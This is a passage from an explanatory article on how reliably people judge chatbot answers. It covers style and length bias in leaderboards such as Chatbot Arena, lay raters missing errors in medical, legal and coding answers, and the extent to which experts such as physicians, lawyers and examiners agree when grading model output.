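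Chatbot Arena fits that conclusion less well. Its raters are members of the public who compare answers to their own questions, and their preference for agreement was strongest when they were wrong about a moral or personal matter. It was also stronger when the stakes were high (16.3 points) than when they were low (7.8), whereas in Anthropic's data it was weaker when the stakes were high (2.9) than when they were low (12.5). The researchers think the instructions may partly explain such differences. Arena users pick a personal favourite, while Community Alignment, which recruited people in five countries for research on diverse values, may have encouraged more reflection.

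These are still correlations. An agreeable response may also be longer, friendlier or from a better model, and the comparison doesn't separate these.

### Length and formatting on public leaderboards

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now Arena, ranks models by the public's votes between pairs of anonymous responses. In 2024 its organisers tried to find out how much style affects the rankings. The leaderboard uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every language model a strength and assumes that the gap between two strengths determines who wins:

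probability that A beats B = σ(strength of A − strength of B)

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. Equal strengths give 50%. The adjustment described in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adds terms for differences in style:

probability that A beats B = σ(strength of A − strength of B + weight × style difference)

The regression estimates all the strengths and weights together from the votes. If raters often choose the longer response whichever model wrote it, length gets a positive weight, and a model that wins mainly because its responses are longer gets a lower strength. The adjusted ranking estimates which model would win if both responses had the same style.

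LMSYS measured length in tokens, the words and fragments of words that models process, and divided the difference between the two responses' lengths by their combined length. On this measure, responses of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33, while responses of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02. The other style features were the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages.

After rescaling, length had a weight of 0.249, far above lists (0.031), headings (0.024) and bold text (0.019). If the rescaling uses standard deviations, as is usual, a response one standard deviation longer would win about 56% of the time against an equally strong model. That is a small advantage on a single vote, but it can matter a lot when many models are closely matched.

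| Model | Original rank | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini tied for sixth place before the adjustment for style. Afterwards they ranked 4th, 11th and 18th respectively. The top model stayed first, so style wasn't the only reason for its success.

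Length and style also affect how people rate newer models. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard on which people compare two responses in the middle of their own conversations. A response that was 2,000 tokens shorter than the other won 20% of the time, and one that was 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Adjusting for style moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth and GPT-5 Chat from second to first. Nearly 89% of the users had a college degree, so a preference for longer responses isn't confined to people with little education.

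Users also preferred responses that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests users may associate waiting with careful thought, though slower models may also write better answers in ways the regression doesn't capture.

Arena has continued to add terms to its regression. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, extended it to emoji and emotional tone. In May 2026, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena corrected for two biases in votes collected during ordinary chats. People favoured the response on the left and models from the same company as the one they had just been talking to.

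Neither leaderboard checks whether the winning response is correct, so the results show that raters still like length and formatting but don't show that these features hide errors. Many of the conversations may contain few errors, since only 12.4% of Showdown's prompts involved coding and 4.0% involved reasoning.

### When the shortcut works

A longer response may be better because it covers something the shorter one left out. The second ibuprofen response is longer partly because it includes the kidney warning. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right. If raters prefer an answer for its reasoning, the regression may attribute their preference to length, and the adjusted ranking will then penalise a model for being thorough.

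Confidence can also be a useful sign that an answer is right. Zhou and colleagues had nine models answer four-option multiple-choice questions and state how sure they were. Answers that expressed certainty were right 53% of the time, compared with 32% for answers that expressed doubt.

Suppose a rater compares one confident and one doubtful answer with these accuracies, and that exactly one of them is right. If the two answers' errors are independent, the confident one is right with this probability:

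(0.53 × 0.68) / (0.53 × 0.68 + 0.32 × 0.47) = 0.71

A rater who knows nothing about the subject could therefore choose correctly about 71% of the time by always picking the more confident answer. But all the raters who used this rule would be wrong about the same 29% of pairs. The models date from 2023, and the rule would become less reliable if models learned to sound confident whether or not they were right.

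To tell whether raters use length and confidence sensibly or are misled by them, researchers need to separate these cues from the quality of the answer. Regressions on existing votes can't fully do this, because they adjust only for what someone has measured. In an experiment, researchers can plant the errors themselves, so they know which answers are false. *Style Over Substance* used deliberately flawed answers and found that raters judged those with factual errors more favourably than those that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. That preference was a mistake if accuracy was what mattered.

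A stricter test would use four versions of one response: accurate and confident, accurate and hesitant, and the same two with a planted error. If raters caught the error less often in the confident version than in the hesitant one, the tone must have hidden it. The experiment on assertiveness came close to this design, but its instructions changed the responses' content as well as their tone.

People can learn to use confidence well when it is reliable. In a version of the capital-city game where the chatbot sounded certain only when it was right, participants made the correct decision 97% of the time, after the researchers removed the worst-performing fifth as likely spammers. In another version, the chatbot gave five confident wrong answers during the first 20 questions, and participants relied on those answers 73% of the time. Its confidence was perfectly reliable for the remaining 30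 questions, but their accuracy recovered only to 86%. These participants learned after every question whether they had been right, which raters of chatbot responses seldom do.

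## Can people judge answers in a field they do not know?

In December 2024, Google's contractor GlobalLogic reportedly told the people who rate Gemini's answers to stop skipping prompts that needed specialised knowledge. It had previously told them to skip a task if they lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)", but now asked them to rate the parts they understood and note that they didn't know the field. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which relies on TechCrunch's account of the internal guidance, adds that raters could still skip a prompt if it was missing much of the information or had harmful content that required special consent forms. One contractor had thought skipping was meant to pass the task to someone better qualified.

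Google replied that raters comment on style and format as well as content, and that they can notice a formatting problem without knowing the subject. It also said that the ratings don't directly affect its algorithms but, taken together, help it measure how well its systems work.

The point about formatting is fair, but raters can keep to the parts they understand only if they know which parts those are. In the ibuprofen example, "generally safe with blood pressure tablets" is plain English, and a lay rater can't tell from the wording that judging it takes pharmacology. Aggregating the ratings doesn't solve this, because most lay raters may accept the same wrong answer.

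### What has changed since

Google's raters had judged unfamiliar subjects before the rule changed. OSnews quotes an earlier Bloomberg report that contract workers with no specific expertise assessed answers on anything from medication doses to state laws. Raters were still doing similar work in September 2025, when the Guardian interviewed one who was under pressure to work faster while handling answers about chemotherapy for bladder cancer. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* reports that GlobalLogic's US raters earned $16 to $21 an hour, which is unlikely to attract many medical specialists. Google again said that the ratings don't directly affect its models.

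Developers have begun to pay large numbers of professionals. Mercor, a company that recruits experts for AI developers, says it hired 30,000 contractors in 2025. They use detailed rubrics to grade a model's attempts at tasks such as writing a financial memo or drafting a legal brief, according to Fortune (2026). *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Gold, 2026) profiles Alice Chiao, a Mercor expert who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford. She asks models questions from her practice, sometimes in a patient's words and sometimes in a doctor's jargon, and steps in when an answer could be misleading, alarmist or unsafe.

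This expertise is expensive. Mercor says its experts earn an average of $111 an hour, compared with $31 for AI trainers in general, according to Dagens PS's Swedish report *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*. Mercor's chief executive says developers want three to four times as many experts as it can supply. He has an interest in saying so, but if he is right, many specialised prompts probably still go to people without the training. Mercor has also caught some contractors using AI to critique the AI, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*, so a developer who pays for a dermatologist's judgment doesn't always get it.

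### Why checking can be as hard as answering

Anyone can check a completed sudoku in far less time than it takes to solve one. Advice is usually harder to check. The rater has to know what the response left out, which source to trust and which qualification matters, and that is almost enough knowledge to write the answer.

Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024), in *Objection Overruled!*, collected answers to the same 18 legal questions from ChatGPT and from specialist lawyers. In one question, a UK homeowner is putting up a metal fence, but the council has refused planning permission and told them to use plain timber. ChatGPT's answer treats the refusal as a sign that the fence breaks the rules, cites sections 106 and 14 of the Town and Country Planning Act 1990, and advises the homeowner to comply. The lawyer answers that a fence doesn't need planning permission if it meets certain requirements,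 which limit its height but not its material or colour. Stricter rules may apply if the house is a listed building or stands in a conservation area or national park.

If the lawyer is right, a lay rater would struggle to find the error in ChatGPT's answer. The Act and its section 106 both exist. The section covers obligations that developers take on when they seek planning permission, so it has little to do with a garden fence, but the rater would have to read and understand it to find that out. The exemption for fences is in a separate order that ChatGPT's answer doesn't mention, and a rater is unlikely to search for an exemption they have never heard of. Most people would trust the council on this question, and the council seems to agree with ChatGPT.

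Another user's landlord verbally allowed a dog but is now threatening eviction under a "no pets" clause. According to ChatGPT's answer, verbal consent could change the contract if there is evidence of it. The lawyer adds that this argument may fail if the contract requires changes to be in writing, because the Supreme Court has confirmed that such clauses are binding. ChatGPT's answer is reasonable but omits this exception. A rater would need to know about the ruling to see that the tenant should check the contract for such a clause before relying on the landlord's promise.

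### Answers that are cheap to check

Some claims need much less knowledge to check. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (科技迷M, 2026) explains that a computer can test whether a program runs and prints the right output, so models can learn to code by trial and error. No such test shows whether a financial analysis is good, so AI companies pay professionals to write down what good work looks like.

Even a cheap check usually settles only part of what the user needs to know:

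| Part of the response | Cheap check | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| A program | Run it on a few inputs | Whether it works on other inputs and does what the user wanted |
| A quotation | Find it in the original text | Whether the context changes its meaning |
| A calculation | Repeat it | Whether it was the right calculation |
| A reference to a law | Look up the section | Whether it applies, and whether another rule overrides it |

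Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, show how much a quick test of a program can miss. They examined ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help one another, and found incorrect information in 52% of them. The model was GPT-3.5, so the error rate is out of date, but the kinds of error are still informative.

Only 2% of the errors in the code were syntax errors, which a computer usually reports. Faulty logic accounted for 48%. In one example, a loop would run only while a number was both less than 0 and greater than 10. No number is both, so the loop would never run, and the computer wouldn't necessarily report an error.

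ChatGPT misunderstood the question in 54% of its wrong answers. One user asked about the differences between three settings that control access to parts of a Java program, and it responded at length with definitions of related concepts. A rater could confirm every definition and still miss that the response hadn't explained the differences.

### Programmers who could run the code

Kabir and colleagues then tested whether people notice such errors. They recruited 12 programmers, mostly graduate students, with three to eight years of experience. For each question, the programmers read one answer from ChatGPT and one from a person, without being told which was which, and rated both for correctness and quality. They could search the web, read documentation and run the code, but they couldn't look at Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT the same question. ChatGPT had answered five of the study's eight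 questions incorrectly.

The programmers failed to recognise incorrect answers 39% of the time. They still noticed a good deal, since they preferred the human answers in about 65% of cases and rated them more correct on average (4.41 out of 5, compared with 3.21). But when they preferred ChatGPT's answer, it was wrong 77% of the time. ChatGPT was wrong on 62.5% of the questions, so the programmers don't seem to have favoured it mainly where it was right.

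Participants often missed errors when checking meant running code in a separate tool or reading long documentation. Everyone tested code from at least one answer, but in 20 minutes they got through about five questions on average, with two answers each, which left roughly two minutes per answer. A rater who can run a program may still decide that it isn't worth the time, especially if the explanation is convincing. Seven of the 12 participants said that ChatGPT's logical and easy-to-read explanations had persuaded them.

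Six programmers also blamed their own lack of expertise, but the researchers found no significant relationship between familiarity with a topic and overlooking wrong answers. This is weak evidence that expertise doesn't matter, because such a small study could detect only a large effect, the programmers rated their own familiarity, and they could skip topics they didn't know.

### Half an hour with a search engine

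Searching the web can be of little help to raters who can't test an answer themselves. GPQA is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which specialists wrote to be "Google-proof", meaning hard to answer with a web search. Highly skilled people from outside each field spent more than 30 minutes per question on average, with unrestricted access to the web, and got 34% right, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), which summarises the test. Random guessing among the four options would score 25%.

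People who had or were studying for a PhD in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% after a correction for mistakes that they identified in retrospect. The gap between outsiders and experts looks even larger after allowing for lucky guesses. The calculation has the same form as kappa:

(0.34 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.12

The outsiders scored as if they had known the answer to 12% of the questions and guessed the rest. For experts, the figure is 53%, or 65% with the corrected score.

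The outsiders only had to recognise the right answer among each question's options, much as a rater does. If they had compared one right and one wrong answer, could identify the right one in the same 12% of cases and guessed in the rest, they would have chosen correctly about 56% of the time (0.12 + 0.88 × 0.5). This is only a rough guide to real rating, because a chatbot usually explains its answer. The explanation gives the rater steps to check, but it may also be persuasive and wrong.

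GPQA is also close to a worst case, because its writers made the questions hard to answer by searching the web. A rater might settle the ibuprofen question in a few minutes on a pharmacist's website, if they thought to ask which tablets it covered.

### Medical answers

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested whether lay readers can tell accurate medical answers from inaccurate ones. They took 150 questions and doctors' answers from HealthTap, an online healthcare platform, and had GPT-3 answer the same questions. Four doctors judged whether each AI answer was accurate, choosing "yes", "maybe" or "no". By their combined verdicts, 56% of the AI answers had high accuracy and 44% had low.

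The researchers selected 30 answers of each kind and 30 by the HealthTap doctors. In the main experiment, 96 lay readers each judged ten question-and-answer pairs without knowing who wrote the answers. They said whether each answer was valid and rated it from 1 to 5 on the other points.

| Lay readers' judgment | Doctors' answers | AI, high accuracy | AI, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
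| Understood it | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |
| Trusted it | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Found it complete and satisfactory | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow its advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

Lay readers gave the accurate AI answers slightly better ratings than the inaccurate ones, but the difference was too small to be much use. Suppose a developer has equal numbers of accurate and inaccurate answers, and a reader calls one of them valid. The probability that it is accurate rises only from 50% to about 52%:

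0.95 / (0.95 + 0.87) = 0.52

An answer that a lay reader calls invalid has a 72% chance of being inaccurate (0.13 / (0.13 + 0.05)). Such an objection is therefore worth following up, but readers objected to only 13% of the inaccurate answers.

One of the questions shows why inaccurate answers can be hard to spot. A patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, because the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by draining the air around it. GPT-3's answer was that the surgery might help but wasn't guaranteed to. Surgeons use lung reduction for emphysema of the lungs, a different condition with a similar name, so the suggestion sounds plausible to an outsider. The answer is also cautious, so a rater who distrusts confident answers would be no more likely to notice the error.

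An answer could be labelled "low accuracy" if three doctors said "maybe" and the fourth said "yes", so the label doesn't always mean that the answer was false. The doctors who sorted the answers also knew that AI had written them, which may have made them stricter. When six other doctors judged the AI and HealthTap answers without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy. Some of the lay readers' apparent mistakes may therefore have been reasonable judgments.

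GPT-3 is now very old, so the study is weak evidence of how often medical chatbots are wrong today. Shekar and colleagues expect lay readers to have the same difficulty with newer models, which can still make mistakes. That seems likely, since lay readers missed most of the inaccuracies even in GPT-3's answers.

### Legal advice

Schneiders and colleagues tested how willing lay people were to act on the legal advice the researchers had collected. In the first experiment, 100 people living in the UK each read 18 cases, nine with advice from ChatGPT and nine with advice from a lawyer. For each case, they rated from 1 to 9 how strongly they agreed that they would feel confident acting on the advice.

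Participants who didn't know the source were more willing to act on ChatGPT's advice (average rating 7.23) than on the lawyers' (6.74). A second experiment with 78 other people gave a similar result (7.08 and 6.82). When participants knew who had written each answer, the difference nearly disappeared (7.42 and 7.30).

Nobody checked how accurate either set of answers was, so these results don't show that lay people preferred worse advice. But readers rated both sources highly, so in a case like the fence, where ChatGPT and the lawyer disagree, some were probably ready to act on wrong advice.

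A preference for longer answers can't explain the result, since ChatGPT's advice averaged 124 words and the lawyers' 170. ChatGPT's advice was also harder to read by a standard measure. The researchers suggest that people may have mistaken complexity for quality. They also note that lawyers tend to hedge and set out both sides of an argument, and rarely give advice in a single paragraph.

In a third experiment, 110 people tried to tell who had written each answer. Given one answer of each kind, they would rank the lawyer's as more likely to be a lawyer's about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. So the texts contained some clues to their source, but people who can recognise a lawyer's style may still be unable to tell whether the law is correct.

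### When the model knows more than the rater

The models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* reports that GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 GPQA questions, when the benchmark came out, and that later models have done substantially better. Outsiders' scores on this subset are low by design, because it includes only questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most outsiders got wrong. A high score on multiple-choice science questions also doesn't guarantee good practical advice. Still, a lay rater today may well be judging a system that knows more about the subject than they do.

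As a model makes fewer mistakes, a larger share of a rater's objections are likely to be false alarms. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 40 are wrong. A rater catches 60% of the wrong answers, about the same share as Kabir's programmers caught, and rejects 5% of the right ones, the share of accurate AI answers that Shekar's readers called invalid. The rater then rejects 24 wrong answers and 48 right ones, so two-thirds of the objections are mistaken.

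These rates come from different studies and would change with a stronger model. If its remaining errors are subtler, the rater will catch fewer than 60% of them, and an even larger share of the objections will be mistaken.

### What lay raters can still judge

Lay raters are well placed to judge whether an explanation is clear to someone like them. Shekar's readers found the doctors' answers harder to understand than the AI's, and some of the doctors' answers were badly written. One, about taping an athlete's fingers, contains an unclosed bracket, several typing errors and a sentence that changes direction halfway through. A specialist might fill in the gaps without noticing that a patient couldn't.

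Lay raters can also check whether a response answers the question, keeps to a requested length or uses the right tone. Hosking's crowdworkers almost always marked down responses that answered a different request. Some paid rating work concentrates on these qualities. 科技迷M's article describes a former journalist and content marketer, whom it calls Katya, who assessed real conversations for Mercor. Many of the users reportedly seemed to be people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising English, and Katya judged how well the chatbot followed instructions and whether its tone was suitable. Her background probably prepared her well for that.

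A developer needs to keep judgments of clarity and politeness separate from judgments of correctness. If a rater gives the lung surgery answer a single high score because it is clear and polite, training on that score also rewards the medical claim, even if that claim is wrong.

Even judging whether a response followed an instruction can require specialised knowledge. The homeowner with the fence asked for advice that referred to relevant sections of UK law. ChatGPT cited two sections, but only someone who knows planning law can judge whether they are relevant.

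## Do experts judge reliably in their own fields?

Experts know far more about their subjects than lay raters do, but they still make mistakes. GPQA's specialists at first got about a third of its questions wrong. A pharmacist should judge the two ibuprofen responses much better than a lay rater, but a developer who relies on one pharmacist still needs to know whether a second would agree and whether both could be wrong.

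### Physicians in HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) tests how well models answer health questions. Physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), a paper on a Chinese medical benchmark, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation.

OpenAI also tested whether physicians agreed when they applied 34 broader criteria. Each physician read a conversation, a model's response and one criterion, and judged only whether the response met that criterion. An invented example for the ibuprofen question is that the response asks for any missing information that affects the advice. This task is easier than a preference comparison in one respect, because the criterion tells the physician what to look for.

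*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) re-analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians. Most cases had two judgments, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. OpenAI's own figures for agreement between physicians are lower, at 55% to 75%, probably because OpenAI used a stricter measure called macro F1. Physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 on this measure, depending on the theme of the conversation.

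To calculate macro F1, treat one physician's verdicts as correct and another's as predictions. For the verdict "met", precision is the share of the second physician's "met" verdicts that match the first physician's. Recall is the share of the first physician's "met" verdicts that the second also gave. Then:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", so the rarer verdict counts as much as the common one. HealthBench's physicians said "met" 77% of the time. Two people giving random verdicts at that rate would agree on about 65% of cases, but their macro F1 would be only 0.50. Scores of 0.57 to 0.73 are 14% to 46% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The overall figures imply a kappa a little under 0.4, not far above the 0.33 that UPHELD's raters reached on everyday conversation.

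Physicians disagreed least about how a response handles uncertainty (hedging, 19.2% of cases) and most about whether it asks for information it needs (context seeking, 30.0%). The two ibuprofen responses differ mainly in context seeking.

Physicians also disagree about diagnoses. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists' readings of breast biopsies agreed 75.3% of the time overall, but only 48% on one borderline type of case.

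### What divides the physicians

Differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so a few unusually strict or lenient physicians don't explain the disagreement. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%, and the other 81.8% came from the particular case or from noise. Nobody judged the same case twice, so the researchers couldn't separate a physician's settled view of a case from a verdict that might change the next day. The noise could be large, since pathologists who looked at the same borderline biopsies again repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

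Narrow specialisms are another possible cause, because a cardiologist may know little about skin conditions. Borgohain and Mariathas found no effect of working within one's own specialty, but they had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that physician usually received, so they could easily have missed an effect.

Missing information mattered more. In a separate exercise, physicians had sorted some of the questions by what was uncertain about them:

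| What was uncertain | Cases | Share on which physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only things that medicine itself can't settle | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Something that more information could settle | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Physicians disagreed no more often when the medicine was uncertain than when there was no uncertainty. They disagreed about twice as often when the question was ambiguous or left out information, such as by mentioning "my blood pressure tablets" without naming the drug. Supplying the missing facts might therefore make expert judgments more consistent, but nobody tested this. The three groups of questions may also have involved different criteria, some of them harder to apply. Which group a question belonged to explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

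OpenAI's successor to the benchmark, HealthBench Professional, covers questions that clinicians ask in their work. It has 525 cases, according to *InclusionMed* (2026). OpenMFM's slide set *HealthBench Professional* (2026) reports that at least three physicians reviewed each example over three phases. Repeated review can catch mistakes that one physician would miss, but the final version of an example doesn't show how much the physicians disagreed at first.

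### Professionals comparing finished work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models on work from 44 occupations, including nursing, law and finance. For each of 220 tasks, experts in the occupation compared a model's work with a professional's without being told which was which. The tasks took professionals about nine and a half hours on average, and each comparison took more than an hour. At nine comparisons per task, testing one model took about 2,000 hours of expert time.

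The researchers gave each judgment a score of 1 if the expert preferred the model's work, 0 if the expert preferred the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. They then measured how far two experts agreed:

agreement = 1 − |first expert's score − second expert's score|

Agreement between experts averaged 70.8% over all pairs. A pair scored 0.5 if one expert preferred the model's work and the other called a tie.

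Two experts who chose at random and never called a tie would score 50%. If they picked all three options equally often, they would score 56%, because a tie counts as half agreement with either choice. On these assumptions, the GDPval experts were 34% to 42% of the way from chance to perfect agreement, much like the physicians. Patwardhan and colleagues write that kappa and similar measures apply less directly to ordered scores, but weighted kappa and Krippendorff's alpha can handle them.

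Missing information is a less likely explanation here, since experts considered 89% of the tasks well specified. The experts may have disagreed because they gave different weight to the same qualities. They often considered structure, style and appearance as well as correctness. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on appearance, such as slide layout, and GPT-5 on accuracy. Two accountants could agree that a report is well laid out but has a wrong total, and still disagree about whether it is better than a plain report with the right total.

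Experts agreed more about the weaker models, whose work was easier to distinguish from a professional's. If that pattern holds, agreement will fall as models improve, even if experts remain just as careful. The experts may also have recognised some of the models, since Grok's work occasionally included its name.

### How far lawyers agree

Lawyers' agreement ranges from moderate to very high, depending on what they judge. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026) surveys research on grading legal answers, and the table combines some of its figures with figures from two other papers. One measure in the table is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers. The measures aren't interchangeable, so small gaps between rows mean little.

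| What the lawyers judged | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Models' answers to Swiss law exams | 0.49 (weighted kappa) |
| Answers to German legal cases, by people and models | 0.63 (intraclass correlation) |
| Models' legal research, one criterion at a time | 0.64 (kappa) |
| Models' answers to Greek bar exam questions | 0.74 (alpha) |
| Models' legal reasoning, one issue at a time | 0.87 (alpha) |

The highest figure comes from *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025), in which two lawyers checked whether a model had covered each legal issue and got it right. The lawyers were stricter than AI judges, which sometimes treated similar legal concepts as the same. So experts can agree closely on fine distinctions when they know exactly which ones to check.

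In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), three attorneys judged 341 rubric items and matched the majority verdict 83.4% of the time. That figure may overstate how often they agreed with each other. If each attorney's own vote counted towards the majority, pairs of attorneys agreed on only about 67% of the items on average.

High agreement can also come from easy material. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two annotators scored text that a model had extracted from court judgments. They gave exactly the same score between 64% and 100% of the time, depending on which quality they were rating. But most items got the same rating as one another, so the result doesn't show that both annotators would notice a flaw.

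Nagl also describes JudgmentBench, a study that tested whether attorneys' judgements were right. Researchers prompted a model to answer 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, so they knew the intended order. When practising attorneys compared the answers in pairs, their ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with that order. When attorneys scored the answers against a rubric, the correlation was only 0.15. They could evidently see differences in quality that the rubric scores did not reflect. However, the prompts had made the answers better or worse in every respect, which is easier to notice than one missing exception in an otherwise excellent answer.

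Averaging reduces the noise in experts' scores too. In a 1968 study that Nagl cites, 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. A single professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, compared with 0.96 for the average of all 17. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts almost exactly this improvement.

### The same omission, scored 1 and 8

Experts can notice the same flaw and still give very different scores. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three examiners graded 15 answers to a mock Thai bar exam. Four bar candidates and a language model had each answered three questions. The examiners didn't know that one of the participants was a language model.

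The official rules grade answers on both the correctness of the conclusion and the quality of the reasoning. An answer with the right conclusion earns 0 to 1 out of 10 if its reasoning is "unusable" and 7 to 8 if its reasoning is "good".

One question was whether an outsider who had dealt with a company in good faith could hold the company to its director's actions. In three answers, the participant reached the right conclusion but cited only the general rule and omitted the good-faith exception on which the conclusion depended. One examiner scored these answers 1, 1 and 2, while the other two scored them between 6 and 8. According to Akarajaradwong and colleagues, all the examiners saw the omission, but the marking rules don't specify whether it makes the reasoning unusable or merely incomplete.

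The examiners' alpha was −0.34 on this question, meaning they agreed less than they would by chance, and 0.75 on the other two. Over all 15 answers it was 0.36, but with so few answers the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.7. The disagreement probably didn't come from a lack of knowledge of company law, because the examiners had written the questions and reference answers themselves. A clearer rule about missing citations might have helped them agree.

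The examiners hadn't graded any practice answers together beforehand. The researchers skipped this step deliberately because they wanted to measure the judgments a developer would get by simply hiring a qualified examiner.

### Criteria that experts can't fully explain

Writing a clearer rule is difficult if experts can't fully describe how they judge. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* examines this problem with nine experts, three language-technology researchers and six people from the IT industry. They had scored AI-generated business proposals based on patents for qualities such as technical validity, market size and innovativeness, and later filled in a questionnaire about their background, their criteria and their reasons for scoring some examples as they did.

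The researchers then adjusted a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to predict each expert's scores. Adding the expert's own criteria to their background information, which the researchers expected to help, made the predictions worse for seven of the nine experts, better for one and no different for the other. For one expert, the share of exact matches fell from about 32% to 18%.

The experts may have relied on experience they couldn't put into words. They also wrote down their criteria after scoring, so they may have been rationalising their scores. But the results could equally show that a small model is bad at applying written criteria. A better test would be to give one expert's criteria to another and check whether their scores moved closer together.

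The experts also made small changes to their own scores. When they rescored some proposals about three months later, 37.5% of the scores were the same, 37.5% were one point higher and 25% were one point lower. The paper doesn't report how many scores this involved, and the percentages would fit as few as eight.

The model matched experts least often on innovativeness, averaging 4% exact matches, compared with 36% on technical validity. To judge whether an idea is new, an expert has to know what already exists, and two experts may know about different products. A proposal's text contains more of the information experts need to judge whether the technology would work.

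### When the categories may be at fault

*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026) tested whether AI-generated questions about astronomy anticipated later research. Raters read a question and the abstracts of papers published after a cut-off date, then decided whether those papers had answered the question, partly addressed it, posed it without resolving it, or not addressed it. They also judged what had happened to the question's premise.

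A non-expert and a professional annotation team, which Mao treats as the expert, labelled the same 90 items without knowing which system had produced each question. The non-expert was the first author of one of the submissions Mao was testing. On both judgments, the two raters gave the same label only 41% to 44% of the time, with a kappa of 0.17.

Mao blames the categories. The raters had step-by-step instructions and worked examples, but they still had to decide whether a paper "substantially" answered a question or only made important progress on it, and careful readers can disagree about that. The team agreed with an AI judge no better on the 31 items where it was most confident than on the others.

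An experiment with the AI judge also suggests that the definitions were too loose. When Mao ran the same prompt again, the judge's labels matched its earlier ones with a kappa above 0.9. When he replaced the label names with codes such as "L1" and left the definitions unchanged, the kappa fell to 0.57, because the judge had been relying partly on the meanings of the names.

But the raters' different backgrounds could also explain the low kappa. The non-expert was more generous about what counted as progress, and someone who knew the field better might be more sceptical. A kappa of 0.17 between two astronomers would be much stronger evidence against the categories. Mao now recommends using fewer labels, defining them by conditions that raters can check, and measuring agreement between human raters before comparing any AI judge with them.

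### Are the experts' answers correct?

Difficult benchmarks let us test whether experts are right, not just whether they agree, because specialists wrote or checked the official answers and other people have since re-examined them.

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions from specialists in many fields. In 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit that develops AI for science, reviewed the text-only chemistry and biology questions. It used an AI agent to compare the official answers with the scientific literature, and had specialists check a sample. FutureHouse estimated that published research directly contradicted about 29% of the answers. Some of these contradictions may reflect real scientific disputes, where a specialist could find papers supporting either answer.

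Epoch AI found errors in its own mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, which contains questions by professional mathematicians. The corrected version, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026), addressed errors in 42% of all the problems. An error can be in a problem's wording as well as its answer, so the share of wrong answers may be lower.

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems that software developers had already screened. According to The Decoder, the auditors examined 138 problems (27.6% of the set) that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of these, or 16% of the whole set, had flawed tests that reject correct solutions.

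These rates are probably much higher than experts' error rates in ordinary work. OpenAI chose problems that models failed, and Humanity's Last Exam includes only questions that leading models got wrong. Both methods tend to select questions with faulty answer keys, because a correct answer to such a question counts as a failure.

Suppose specialists write 1,000 questions and get 50 of the official answers wrong. A model answers 90% of the other 950 correctly and never gives any of the 50 wrong official answers. If the researchers keep only the questions the model is marked wrong on, they keep 95 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones. About 34% of the final set then has a wrong official answer, although the specialists got only 5% of the original answers wrong.

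The same thing can happen when experts rate a strong model, because many of their objections, like those of lay raters, will be mistaken. A developer who trains only on cases where the expert and the model disagree would collect a disproportionate share of these mistakes.

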